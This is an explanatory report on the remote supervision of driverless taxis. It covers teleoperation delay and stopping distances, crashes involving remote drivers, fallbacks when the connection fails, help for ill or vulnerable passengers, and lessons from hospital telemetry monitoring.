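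The course was about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide. Participants had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave around obstacles and stop at a line. They completed the course three times, each time with a different display. One showed pictures from three cameras. Another showed a raised view built from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The third combined a front camera with a lidar view from above.

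| Display | Lap time | Collisions per lap | Distance from stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 149 seconds | 1.5 | 45 cm |
| Lidar | 168 seconds | 1.9 | 28 cm |
| Camera and lidar | 144 seconds | 1.6 | 27 cm |

The stopping results suggest that cameras make it hard to judge where the front of the vehicle is. Kuczma and colleagues attribute this to the way a flat picture compresses depth. However, the only statistically significant difference in driving performance was in lap time between lidar alone and the combined display. Participants rated the combined display easiest to use, but it did not clearly reduce collisions.

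Participants averaged more than one collision per lap with every display, on a small course that took over two minutes to complete, which is more striking than the differences between displays. At walking pace, the vehicle would have travelled less than half a metre during even a 300-millisecond delay, so poor depth perception and inexperience probably explain more of the collisions than delay does. Thirteen of the 18 participants had little or no experience of remote operation, so professionals should do better.

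The 2025 field study of remote driving also found that drivers improved over their first few hundred kilometres. A company that tested only novices might blame its network for mistakes that training would correct. If it tested only experts, it might underestimate how much they had learned to compensate for network delay.

### What displays and speed limits can recover

A predictive display shows the operator where the car will be instead of where it was when the camera recorded it. The software uses the commands the operator has already sent to draw an outline of the car at its expected position before the video catches up. At 10 mph with a 300-millisecond delay, the outline would appear 1.3 metres ahead of the car's position in the video.

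This can remove much of the uncertainty about the operator's own steering, but it cannot show a child who has stepped into the road since the camera recorded the scene. It also doesn't help much if the software misjudges the grip of a wet or sloping surface.

All three displays in Kuczma and colleagues' test included a line showing the vehicle's future path based on its steering angle, so the test does not show how much that line helped. The researchers cite earlier work in which such lines improved operators' performance and confidence. Unlike a full predictive display, a line based on steering angle alone does not correct for delayed video.

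Speed limits offer a more dependable benefit. The distance a car needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × total delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

With the one-second total delay from the table above and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. From 10 mph it needs 6.5 metres, and from 2 mph about one metre. At lower speeds, the car covers less ground during the delay and brakes over a much shorter distance.

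A speed limit could also vary with the connection. If the added delay rose from 300 to 500 milliseconds, slowing the car from 10 mph to 6 would keep the distance it covers during that delay at 1.3 metres. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Neumeier and Christian Facchi to plan routes through areas with a good enough network and adjust the car's speed to the connection, curves and the distance to the vehicle in front.

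The car can also check the operator's commands. In the shared control that Hans and Walter describe, automatic emergency braking can override a remote driver who is about to hit something. The sensors and brakes are in the car, so the braking does not have to wait for the network. This is probably the best remedy for delay in an emergency, provided the sensors can detect the obstacle.

### Crashes with a remote driver

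Tesla has reported five crashes that occurred while a remote operator was driving, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*. The narratives of three appear in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026):

- In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward. An operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
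- In January 2026, another operator in Austin took over after a request for help with navigation and hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, an operator was moving a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it entered a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the two Austin cars had safety monitors on board but no passengers. A person in the car does not necessarily prevent a remote driver's mistake, especially if they have only seconds to notice it.

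None of the three narratives mentions delay. An added delay of 300 milliseconds would account for 1.1 metres of travel before the fence, 1.2 metres before the barricade and 27 centimetres before the stump. An extra metre could matter in a turn near a kerb. The Houston crash looks more like a failure to see the obstacle, since Tesla described the stump as hidden and the car was moving slower than walking pace.

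Tesla's logs could distinguish between these causes. If the operator braked in time but the command arrived after the impact, delay was to blame. If the operator never braked, investigators would need to see the pictures on the operator's screen. An old or frozen picture would suggest a connection problem. A current picture that clearly showed the fence would suggest operator error, and one that did not show the stump would suggest a problem with the camera or the display.

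We cannot tell from the crash reports how often remote takeovers end in a collision. Lambert notes that every remote takeover in the data did, but companies file these reports only when there is a crash, and Tesla does not disclose how many takeovers end without one.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Remote driving was involved in five of them, or about 12%. That share is worryingly large for something Tesla describes as a rare last resort, but operators do take over in difficult situations. In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over.

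Motorhead also found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, which is unsurprising because neither company lets its remote staff drive. The finding also doesn't show that remote advice is harmless, because crash reports leave out errors that cause no crash, such as the agent's wrong answer in Austin that led to an illegal pass.

Researchers who rely on the reports' data fields would miss some cases. Two of Tesla's five reports did not list a remote operator in the driver field, and all five listed the automated system as engaged. Only the narratives show who was driving, and Tesla withheld those until May 2026.

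### When the connection fails

A car that loses its connection has to operate without the remote supervisor. Waymo wrote that its cars can continue driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Motional's cars are supposed to move to a safe position or stay in one, then stop in a way that suits the road. Nuro said only that its vehicle would "come to a safe state". Tesla did not tell Markey what its car does if the connection fails while an operator is driving it remotely.

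A car that only receives advice from a remote operator should be able to cope with a poor connection, because its own software is driving. Remote driving is harder to back up, since the operator may have taken over because the software could not handle the road. Extra network connections reduce the risk, but Brettin and colleagues point out that a vehicle maker does not control the mobile masts or how busy the network is.

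Even braking in a straight line can cause a crash. Suppose a remotely driven car at 50 km/h loses its connection and brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, stopping in 12 metres. A driver following one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes just as hard and hits the stationary car at about 38 km/h.

If the remotely driven car braked more gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the same following driver would have time to stop. But the car would need 32 metres to stop, with nobody steering it around a bend or a worker in the road. In an earlier simulation, Brettin and colleagues varied both the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and found this fallback unsafe. BSI also warns in its guidance that a straight-line stop will often carry more than a low risk.

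One proposed remedy is a free corridor, in which the operator always keeps enough clear road ahead for the car to stop if the connection fails. However, a driver behind could still hit the car as it brakes, and other road users can enter the corridor before it stops.

Brettin and colleagues propose a stricter condition. They would allow remote operation only where the vehicle has a separate, dedicated system that can carry out a suitable emergency manoeuvre by itself. A remote driver could then guide a car through a building site only if that system could also stop it safely there. This would rule out some of the places where companies most want remote help. It is still the right condition for a car with passengers, because the alternative is to assume that the network will not fail in an emergency.

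### Stopped in the wrong place

A stopped vehicle can still be dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects incidents in which driverless vehicles stopped and caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another car in Austin reportedly stopped in the way of an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting.

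Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual fallback, stopping the vehicle, relies on other road users being able to adapt to it. The incidents they describe show why that is unreliable, but public reports tend to cover stops that obstruct somebody. These reports cannot establish how often stopping prevents a crash, which may be far more common.

Moving out of the lane can also be dangerous. The collection includes a case in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a driverless Cruise robotaxi then dragged her. The robotaxi had stopped after the impact but then tried to pull over with her underneath it. A vehicle has to check whether it is safe to move as well as to stay.

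The Wuhan outage shows how stopping in a bad place can endanger a passenger. One man's car stopped on an expressway, and he remained inside for nearly two hours. If traffic approached at 80 km/h, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, would need about 74 metres to stop. That is manageable in good visibility, but every driver in the lane would have to notice the stationary car in time.

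If 600 vehicles an hour used that lane, about 1,200 would approach during the two hours. Suppose, for illustration, that one driver in 100,000 failed to react. The chance of a collision would be about 1.2%, compared with 0.05% if someone moved the car after five minutes. The car is stopped in both cases, but the longer wait makes a collision about 24 times as likely.

Getting out of the car might be more dangerous than staying in it. A frail person might walk at 0.6 metres per second and so take about six seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane. A vehicle at 80 km/h covers about 130 metres in that time. The passenger would have to judge that gap correctly for every lane, so "stay in the car" may be sensible advice even though staying is dangerous too.

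Here a remote driver could reduce the total risk. If the connection works and the way is clear, driving to the shoulder at 2 mph is probably safer than waiting an hour for a tow truck. Waymo built its unused tool for a similar situation, but only when the car is in the lane beside the shoulder. A car in the middle lane would have farther to go, through traffic its operator can see only on a screen.

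If the connection has failed, somebody has to reach the car and drive it away, as happened in Wuhan. That would be harder with Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. A police officer who found one stopped in a live lane could not simply get in and drive it, because it has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

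## What can a remote supervisor do for a passenger who cannot help themselves?

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. A Waymo employee tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and finally called 911, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the ride ended. Kasendar was fine, and said the response made him more likely to use Waymo. If he had gone into cardiac arrest at the end of the ride, he would almost certainly have died before the firefighters arrived.

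### From silence to an open door

Before an unresponsive passenger gets help, a person or an automated system must detect the problem, and a person must call into the cabin. The car must stop where an emergency crew can reach it. Somebody must then call the emergency services, and the crew must arrive and get into the car.

A passenger who needs help is easiest to detect at the end of a trip, because the car has arrived and nobody has got out. A simple timer could alert an agent after two minutes. During the trip, a sleeping passenger and an unconscious one can look much the same. Someone who had a stroke five minutes into a 40-minute ride might travel for another 35 minutes before anyone had a reason to check.

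Waymo's cars can detect some trouble during a trip. In December 2025 a woman heading to a hospital in San Francisco gave birth on the back seat of one. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote employee called to check on her and then contacted 911. A passenger who faints may be harder to detect, because fainting may not involve the movement and noise that labour usually does.

Rider support staff make the voice call. According to Waymo's passenger safety plan, reproduced in *Appendix to Complaint* (Kronland and Lowe, 2026), a set of exhibits from a legal case against the company, agents typically answer riders' calls and chats within 60 seconds. Agents also call riders if the car detects a problem such as an unfastened seat belt. The 60-second figure covers only passengers who ask for help. TTNews does not report when the employee first spoke to Kasendar or called 911. If the firefighters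 took ten minutes to arrive, Kasendar had been in the parked car for about 45 minutes before anyone called them.

Where the car should stop depends on what is wrong with the passenger. Someone in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions at once, so the car should stop where an ambulance can reach it quickly. A conscious passenger with worsening pain might do better if the car continued to a hospital two minutes away, provided somebody phoned ahead. The agent should make that choice with the emergency dispatcher, who knows where the ambulances are.

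The crew then has to get into an unfamiliar vehicle. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants robotaxi companies to agree on one way to immobilise a car, open its doors and contact its remote staff. A firefighter with a four-minute drive to the scene has no time to look up the model. Waymo puts a code on the window that connects crews to its hotline, and says it has trained more than 11,500 emergency workers in California. A remote agent can help the crew by keeping the car still and telling them how long the passenger has been silent.

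### Ninety-nine calls in Austin

Emergency crews in Austin call these incidents "sleepers". The city recorded 99 of them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about 2.5 a week. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said that only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials put San Francisco's total for 2025 at 250, or nearly five a week.

If the remote employee can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Patterson told the city council that the passenger usually only needs to wake up, and that these calls tie up crews who might be needed elsewhere.

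Calling is still the right decision if:

chance of illness × harm from not calling > chance of sleep × cost of a wasted call

If the chance of illness is 3%, calling an ambulance is justified when the harm from not calling would be more than 97 ÷ 3, or about 32, times the harm from a wasted call. A wasted call may occupy a crew for half an hour, whereas a missed cardiac arrest is fatal, so on an ordinary night the agent should call. The answer is less clear when every ambulance is busy, because a wasted call may then delay help for someone else who is dying.

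The 3% figure is only a rough guide to how many passengers were seriously ill, because crews can treat some people on the spot and may take others to hospital as a precaution. The figure also leaves out any ill passenger whom staff mistook for a sleeping one and never reported. TTNews notes that robotaxi companies do not publish figures on sleeping passengers or emergencies during rides, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases staff miss.

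Waiting longer before calling would reduce false alarms, since some sleepers would wake up, but it would delay help for ill passengers by just as long. Better information would avoid that trade-off. If a cabin sensor could confirm that 90 of Austin's roughly 96 sleepers were breathing, only the other six would need the full response to a possible heart attack. But breathing doesn't rule out a stroke, an overdose or dangerously low blood sugar, so the sensor should lower the priority of a call, not cancel it. For a breathing passenger, the city might send one paramedic instead of a fire engine.

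The company could also send someone to the car. Robotaxi companies already pay nearby gig workers to shut doors that passengers have left open. A gig worker could knock on the window, but should not be the only person sent to someone who may be ill. A roadside employee with first-aid training would be better, if one could arrive soon enough.

Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told TTNews that companies have less incentive to solve such problems when someone else takes responsibility for them, and that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. Charging companies for every call would shift the cost to them, but would also give their staff a reason to wait longer before calling. A city could avoid this by charging only when the company had skipped agreed steps, such as turning on the cabin lights and ringing the passenger's phone.

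### The limits of a voice

A remote supervisor can use a loudspeaker to wake a light sleeper, calm a frightened passenger, or ask someone in pain where it hurts. The supervisor can't shake a sleeping passenger as a taxi driver can, feel for a pulse, roll an unconscious person onto their side to keep the airway clear, or press on a wound. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the passenger may be asleep, drunk or deaf, or may have lost the ability to speak.

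David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know how to respond. Some drivers would panic, or leave a drunk passenger on the pavement, but even an untrained driver can call 911 and follow the dispatcher's instructions for chest compressions. A remote agent who knows those instructions would still need someone in the car to carry them out.

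An agent's response time matters more for passengers who can speak but can't get out. When California's regulator asked about a standard for response times, Waymo opposed one. It argued that staffing and response times may change as fleets grow, and that companies should instead describe their expected times in their safety plans. A limit for emergency calls alone would be more practical than one for every call, which could waste staff time on questions about lost belongings. Companies can already separate emergency calls from others. Zoox has an emergency button above its passengers, and Waymo has a screen prompt for urgent requests.

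### Children riding alone

A healthy 15-year-old can use an emergency button, but may not know when to press it or whether it is safe to get out. Waymo's rules in California require anyone under 18 to ride with an adult account holder. Many parents ignore this rule, according to Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* (2026).

Laura Mancuso's 15-year-old daughter needed to cross San Francisco after dark and neither parent could drive her, so they installed the Waymo app on the girl's phone and connected it to her father's account. Another mother relies on Waymo to drive her children, aged 14 and 11. Parents told a newspaper that they trusted the cars more than ride-hailing drivers or a 16-year-old friend with a new licence.

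Those reasons are sensible on a normal evening, but on the day of the San Francisco blackout, a 14-year-old at a shopping centre couldn't book a Waymo. Her mother had no car with her to fetch her, and the girl spent an hour and a half on public transport. A child inside a stalled car would have been in a more difficult position.

In the Phoenix area, Waymo has allowed 14- to 17-year-olds to ride without an adult since July 2025, on accounts linked to a parent's. Under Waymo's published rider rules, they can bring up to three guests aged 14 or over. Parents can follow the trip and receive alerts, which in effect makes them a second remote supervisor. Because they know the child, they may realise sooner than a stranger would that something is wrong, but they may be an hour's drive away.

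Waymo wants to offer the same accounts in California. It told the regulator that the risks are generally similar to those of ride-hailing or public transport. Los Angeles's transport department wanted more research first. Waymo replied that the state had not required such research before letting ride-hailing companies carry minors. San Francisco's county transportation authority said it was premature to let children ride alone.

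Waymo's comparison leaves out the driver in buses and ride-hailing cars, who can help if a child falls ill or the vehicle breaks down. But a driver can also be a danger to a child travelling alone. The regulator asked whether it should require background checks for field staff who might meet a child in person. That would be sensible, since the first adult to reach a stranded child could be a roadside worker.

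### California's ban in dispute

The California Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to ensure that only adults can charter their cars. On 27 March 2026, the Service Employees International Union and three of its local branches filed a complaint that Waymo had broken this rule, and one of the branches, SEIU 1021, said Waymo had done so knowingly. The unions want Waymo fined and its permit suspended, according to the Daily Journal. They also want compulsory age verification, stricter account controls and regular reports.

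Waymo admitted in May that minors had used its service alone, but argued that the rule bars them only from chartering a car, not from riding in one. CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) summarises both sides. Waymo's reading fits the rule's wording, but if Mancuso's daughter ordered the car herself through her father's account, the commission could reasonably find that she had chartered it.

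Both sides also have commercial interests. The unions argue that Waymo takes business from members who drive for ride-hailing companies. Waymo replies that some of those drivers carry minors illegally too, but parents can't judge from either argument whether the ride is safe.

Waymo has begun checking riders' ages. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Robotaxis Are Now Asking Riders To Prove Their Age* reports that support staff contacted several adults, including a 35-year-old engineer, after cabin cameras wrongly identified them as minors. A stricter check catches more children but also interrupts more adults, a trade-off similar to the one over sleeping passengers.

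Even when a child is correctly identified, they are already in the car, and ordering a 12-year-old out on an unfamiliar street could be far more dangerous than finishing the trip. A safer procedure would be to call the account holder, take the child to a place where an adult is waiting, and suspend the account afterwards.

On 14 August 2026 the commission's staff approved the revised passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted in January with *Advice Letter 0004* (Waymo, 2026). The approval, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), says that staff had asked in May for more information on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo replied two weeks later.

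In the letter, staff found Waymo's reply "responsive" to their request and the plan "complete relative to the requirements". So Waymo had described its measures, but the letter contains no evidence that they work. It lists age requirements for accounts, detection inside the car, enforcement of the terms of service, and a procedure for when staff identify a minor, without describing the procedure or giving the number of minors Waymo has found. The approval let Waymo expand its service to more of the state and use a new vehicle model, but did not change the age rule.

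The commission is considering whether to change that rule in a separate proceeding, which it opened in August 2025 (CPUC, 2025). *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal dated 4 September, would settle several other questions but leave unaccompanied minors for a later decision. In the union case, briefs are due on 7 and 23 December 2026, and a decision should follow within 60 days of the case closing. Even if the unions win, they may not get compulsory age checks for the whole industry, because the commission makes new rules in rulemakings, not in complaint cases.

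California's Department of Motor Vehicles took stronger action on a different matter on 17 November, when it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order does not restrict who may ride in the cars.

### A door opened at 35 mph

In November 2025 a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out in Scottsdale, Arizona. Waymo said he had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to leave before the car stopped. But a police officer overheard the boy say that the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports both versions. Recordings from the cabin might show which is right.

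On Waymo's account, a remote supervisor had almost no chance to prevent the injury. A car braking firmly from 35 mph, at 5 metres per second squared, stops in about three seconds, so even an agent who answered in ten seconds would have been too late. A driver might have seen the boy reach for the handle and shouted at him, but in a driverless car the software has to respond.

Slowing the car may not be enough to protect a passenger who opens a door. In June 2026 a passenger in San Francisco unbuckled and opened a rear door of a moving Waymo. The car detected the open door and began to slow in its lane, but the crash report filed with NHTSA (2026) records a collision involving the passenger at 6 mph. Doors that stay locked until the car has stopped would prevent some of these injuries, though passengers would still need a way out in a fire.

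The Scottsdale car stayed on the boy's foot until emergency workers lifted it. Keeping it still may have been right, since moving a wheel resting on someone can make the injury worse. The lack of any call from Waymo in KQED's account is more troubling. A passer-by heard the boy screaming and called for help, and an agent with a live view and working microphones should have been able to call at least as quickly.

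### The police call in San Mateo

Waymo's monitoring worked faster in San Mateo, California, on 6 July 2026, but the representative misread what the cabin camera showed. The representative saw two 15-year-old passengers, apparently drunk and firing what looked like a gun out of the window, and called the police, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026).

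Ding (2026), in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*, reports that Waymo sent the teenagers' car into a parking lot, and the operator told them that it had a fault and could not continue. About half a dozen officers then ordered them out. The teenagers' guns were toys that fired water beads, and police released the pair to their parents.

The agent had good reason to call, because people outside could have been in danger if the gun had been real. But police told the American broadcaster NPR that they carried out a high-risk stop because they had received a report of a "firearm", according to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), an NPR story republished by Michigan Public. Such a stop can be extremely dangerous for a teenager holding a toy. An agent who isn't sure whether a gun is real should tell the dispatcher exactly what is visible, including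 the passengers' apparent ages, and that the gun may be a toy.

The false story about a fault may have kept the teenagers calm, but it could backfire with other passengers. Someone with dementia who hears that the car has broken down might get out and wander off, and anyone who later learned that the story was false might not believe a real warning.

### Deaf, blind and confused passengers

Remote help works best for passengers who only need information. A blind rider can make a waiting Waymo honk or chime to help find it, and can turn on spoken explanations of what the car is doing. If the rider still can't find the car, a support agent can look through its cameras and give directions. A human driver could get out and offer an arm, but many blind people manage well with good directions.

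Deaf riders can contact Waymo's support staff by chat while they are awake, but they may sleep through every announcement meant to wake them, and the agent may take the silence for illness. Waymo could let riders record in their account that they are deaf, so the agent would know to flash the cabin lights or make the rider's phone vibrate before calling 911.

Waymo works with organisations for people with cognitive disabilities, but its plan has no feature specifically for someone who becomes confused during a trip. Many of its tools depend on the rider following instructions, and a remote agent can keep talking to the rider but cannot walk them to the door. A passenger with dementia may not recognise the destination, may press the button that makes the car pull over, or may be frightened by a voice from the ceiling.

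Linked accounts like those for teenagers in Phoenix could help. A daughter could follow her father's trip, speak to him in a familiar voice, and make sure someone met the car. The company would still need a rule for what happens when nobody is there to meet it. Leaving the passenger at the kerb because the trip has ended would be the worst choice, and driving in circles would only gain a little time, so the agent needs a staffed place to take them.

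### Wheelchairs and the walk to the car

For riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, Waymo's app arranges a van from a partner company instead of a driverless car. The van's driver is trained to work with disabled riders and can lower the ramp, strap down the wheelchair and check the passenger's belt. A remote agent might notice a loose strap on camera but could not tighten it.

People with other mobility needs can also book these vans. This is useful for an older person who can sit in an ordinary car but needs someone to carry a walking frame or steady them on a wet step. Waymo is still expanding the service, so a rider's options depend on where they live.

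For riders who can walk a little, Waymo offers a setting that keeps the walk short even if the car takes a longer route. It also makes the car much less likely to stop on the wrong side of the street. The app warns of a long walk before the rider books, and an agent can delay the car's departure if the rider is struggling to reach it. These features are practical, but none of them physically helps the rider to the car. If a frail passenger falls between the front door and the car, an agent who happens to see it can only call someone.

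The app could ask at booking whether the rider needs help getting to the car, and offer a van with a driver if so. This would be much safer than discovering the problem after the passenger has arrived at a house with six steps and nobody at home.

### Travelling without a driver

The National Federation of the Blind of California and LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired were among 29 supporters who wrote to the regulator about Waymo's plan to expand in California, and a San Diego seniors' foundation wrote later. Waymo lists LightHouse and the National Federation of the Blind among its partners, so they are not entirely independent of it. They also represent people who cannot drive and have good reason to want another way to travel.

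Having no driver can be an advantage. Some taxi drivers refuse guide dogs, whereas Waymo accepts service animals without notice or paperwork. It also removes the risk of a driver harassing or assaulting the passenger. Waymo wrote to the regulator that a driver's presence can create risks.

Weighing that benefit against the loss of onboard help would require knowing how often drivers harm passengers and how often passengers come to harm because nobody was with them. Robotaxi companies do not publish the second figure. But the balance differs from one passenger to another. A blind adult who travels confidently may gain a lot of freedom and lose little, while someone who has frequent seizures or cannot leave the car unaided has much more to lose.

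Robotaxis that help some disabled people can also hinder others. San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's plan partly because stalled robotaxis could block its buses, trolleys and paratransit, the service for disabled people who can't use ordinary public transport. Regulators ruled the objection outside the scope of their review, but a stalled car could still make a paratransit passenger late for dialysis.

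### Who should watch the cabin?

A remote supervisor usually needs a camera to notice a passenger who can't call for help. Waymo records video during trips. Support staff may review it later or watch live "in more urgent circumstances", according to askhoma's *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*, a repost of a Wired report. Waymo also uses the cameras to check for dirt, lost property and broken rules, and to improve its products. It says it does not use facial recognition to identify people.

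Security expert Bruce Schneier compares the cameras to a taxi driver watching the back seat in the mirror. The comparison holds for the watching, but a driver's glance leaves no recording for police or the company to examine later. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told NPR that people think a car is private because no one else is in it. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT doubts that passengers fully know how companies will use the data, and rejects the assumption that people have to be monitored at all.

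A service would probably need some monitoring to help an unconscious passenger, but a person need not watch everyone. Software in the car could check for a slumped posture or a lack of breathing, and send video to an agent only after it raised an alarm. The company could delete the remaining video soon after the trip. It could also keep medical alerts separate from searches for spilt drinks, so that passengers could have the alerts without agreeing to the searches.

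Companies can limit who sees the video as well. Motional's vehicle-assistance agents have no view of the cabin, and they don't need one to judge whether a lane is closed. This protects passengers' privacy, but other staff still need to be able to see inside when necessary. The agent helping the car also needs a quick way to reach those staff, because an unexpected stop may frighten a passenger.

Passengers at high risk could choose to be watched more closely. In the earlier example, a watcher looked into each cabin for ten seconds and then left it for two minutes. At that rate, one person doing nothing else could watch 13 passengers, and 1,000 occupied cars would need 77 watchers. If only 2% of the passengers asked for this, two watchers would be enough. Someone with epilepsy might gladly accept the intrusion, and a relative or guardian could decide for a person who cannot consent. The other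 98% would still need automatic alerts, since a healthy passenger who faints will not have signed up.

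## What do hospitals show about watching many patients remotely?

The figure of 13 robotaxi cabins per watcher came from a calculation. Hospitals have measured something similar, because many of them have staff in one room who watch the heart traces of dozens of patients in other rooms.

Hospitals are only partly comparable to driverless cars. Robotaxi passengers lack the protections of hospital patients, who wear sensors and lie in a known bed with a nurse nearby, and whom a doctor has already judged to be at risk. But someone watching many cabins would have much the same task, which is to notice a rare emergency among uneventful screens and get another person to respond. If 48 patients are too many for a trained hospital watcher, 48 cabins are probably too many as well. A number that is safe in a hospital could still be unsafe in cars, where help is farther away. The hospital figures have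 little bearing on Waymo's agents, who only answer requests.

### How many heart traces can one person watch?

Patients outside intensive care often wear a portable monitor that sends their heart trace to a bank of screens, a system called telemetry. In some hospitals, ward nurses glance at the screens between other tasks. Others employ monitor watchers, who are nurses or technicians with no patients of their own to care for. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) cites a national US survey in which 61% of respondents worked at hospitals with monitor watchers, and most of those said the watchers sat away from the ward. One watcher may have 16 to 72 patients, according to Veeva's trial record *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

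In *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015), Segall, Hobbs and colleagues randomly assigned 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to monitor the heart traces of 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours in a laboratory. Most of the traces were recordings from real patients. Participants also had to document events and report them by phone, as they would at work. During the session, a simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood, and the researchers timed how long each participant took to report it.

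Participants took significantly longer to respond when they had more patients to watch. The researchers had set a goal of responding in under 20 seconds, and participants with 48 patients missed it significantly more often than any other group. Participants with more patients also did worse at their other tasks.

Twenty seconds is a strict but reasonable goal. The American Heart Association recommends an electric shock within two minutes of the heart stopping, according to a research grant summary on Grantome. For 30% of patients the shock comes later than that, which halves their chance of leaving hospital alive. A watcher who takes 20 seconds uses a sixth of the two minutes, and somebody still has to reach the bed with a defibrillator.

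The experiment split 42 people across five patient loads, so each group had only eight or nine members, and it could easily have missed a moderate increase in failures between 16 patients and 40. It therefore doesn't show that 40 patients are safe and 48 are not. Still, a hospital that gives one person 72 patients would need good evidence of its own to justify it.

Real watchers also work in harder conditions than Segall's participants did. Technicians at the American health system Carilion Clinic work 12-hour shifts, according to Virginia Tech Carilion, whose researchers study them. They also see emergencies much less often. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* covers 72,199 telemetry orders at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group. Staff called the emergency team in 3.7% of them, and about half of those calls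 were for heart problems. If an order lasts two days on average, which is a guess, someone watching 48 patients would see a cardiac emergency about once every 54 working hours, or every four or five shifts. Segall's participants saw one within four hours, and probably expected something to happen.

In a more recent simulation, *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring*, Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave 12 technicians 36 heart traces on three screens for an hour. The technicians did worse than in the earlier simulation, responding correctly 52% of the time. They scored 0.48 for telling signals from background, on a scale where zero means guessing, and tended not to respond unless they were fairly sure.

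How quickly technicians recognised an alert depended heavily on its type. Urgent alerts, which combined sound and a visual signal, took nine seconds. Less urgent alerts with sound took 35 to 39 seconds, and advisory alerts, which appeared on the screen silently, took 13 minutes. Some of that delay may have been sensible, since advisory alerts matter least, but 13 minutes is far too long for anything that could become dangerous. A passenger who slumps quietly in a robotaxi also gives only a visual signal, so someone watching 36 cabins without an audible alarm might take just as long to notice.

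Sanghavi and colleagues found no significant decline in performance during the hour, although the technicians' workload ratings rose from 38 to 64 out of 100. The sounds may have prevented a decline by repeatedly drawing attention back to the screens. With only 12 participants, the study could also have been too small to detect one.

### When nobody answers the phone

Sandau and Funk describe a 78-year-old woman with advanced dementia who was in an American hospital with a serious infection. She barely spoke and did not follow instructions, so nobody could have expected her to call for help. A technician in another part of the building saw her heart slowing and phoned the ward, but her nurse was busy with another patient and the ward put him on hold. While he waited, he watched her heart slow further and then stop. He rang again and nobody answered. He wondered whether staff were already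 with her, or whether the heart trace was wrong. A nurse who came to check her vital signs found her without a pulse, and 20 minutes of resuscitation failed.

The technician had noticed the problem several minutes before anyone started resuscitation, so giving him fewer patients to watch would not have helped. He needed someone else to call, and Sandau and Funk recommend a written procedure that names a backup and alerts other staff, such as a rapid response team, when the patient's nurse is unavailable. They also suspect that ward staff sometimes treat telemetry as a substitute for checking on the patient in person. Remote watching can make a patient less safe if it leads the people nearby to visit less often.

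San Francisco dispatchers had a similar problem when they waited on hold for Waymo during the power cut. In both cases, someone knew about the danger but could not reach the person who could deal with it.

Better communication equipment can help. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites studies in which hospitals replaced one-way pagers with devices that let nurses reply. The share of messages that got a confirmed response rose from as low as 19% to as high as 100%. When no confirmation comes, the watcher knows to try someone else.

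In the Cleveland Clinic's central monitoring unit, each watcher monitors up to 48 patients, and senior technicians supervise the watchers. The unit can reach nurses on their mobile phones or on a crisis phone in each ward, and a technician can call the emergency team directly. Medical Xpress (2016) reported the results for 99,048 patients. Staff called the emergency team for 3,243 of them, and 979 of those had a change in heart rate or rhythm in the hour before the call. The unit detected the change and accurately notified the ward in 772 of these cases (79%).

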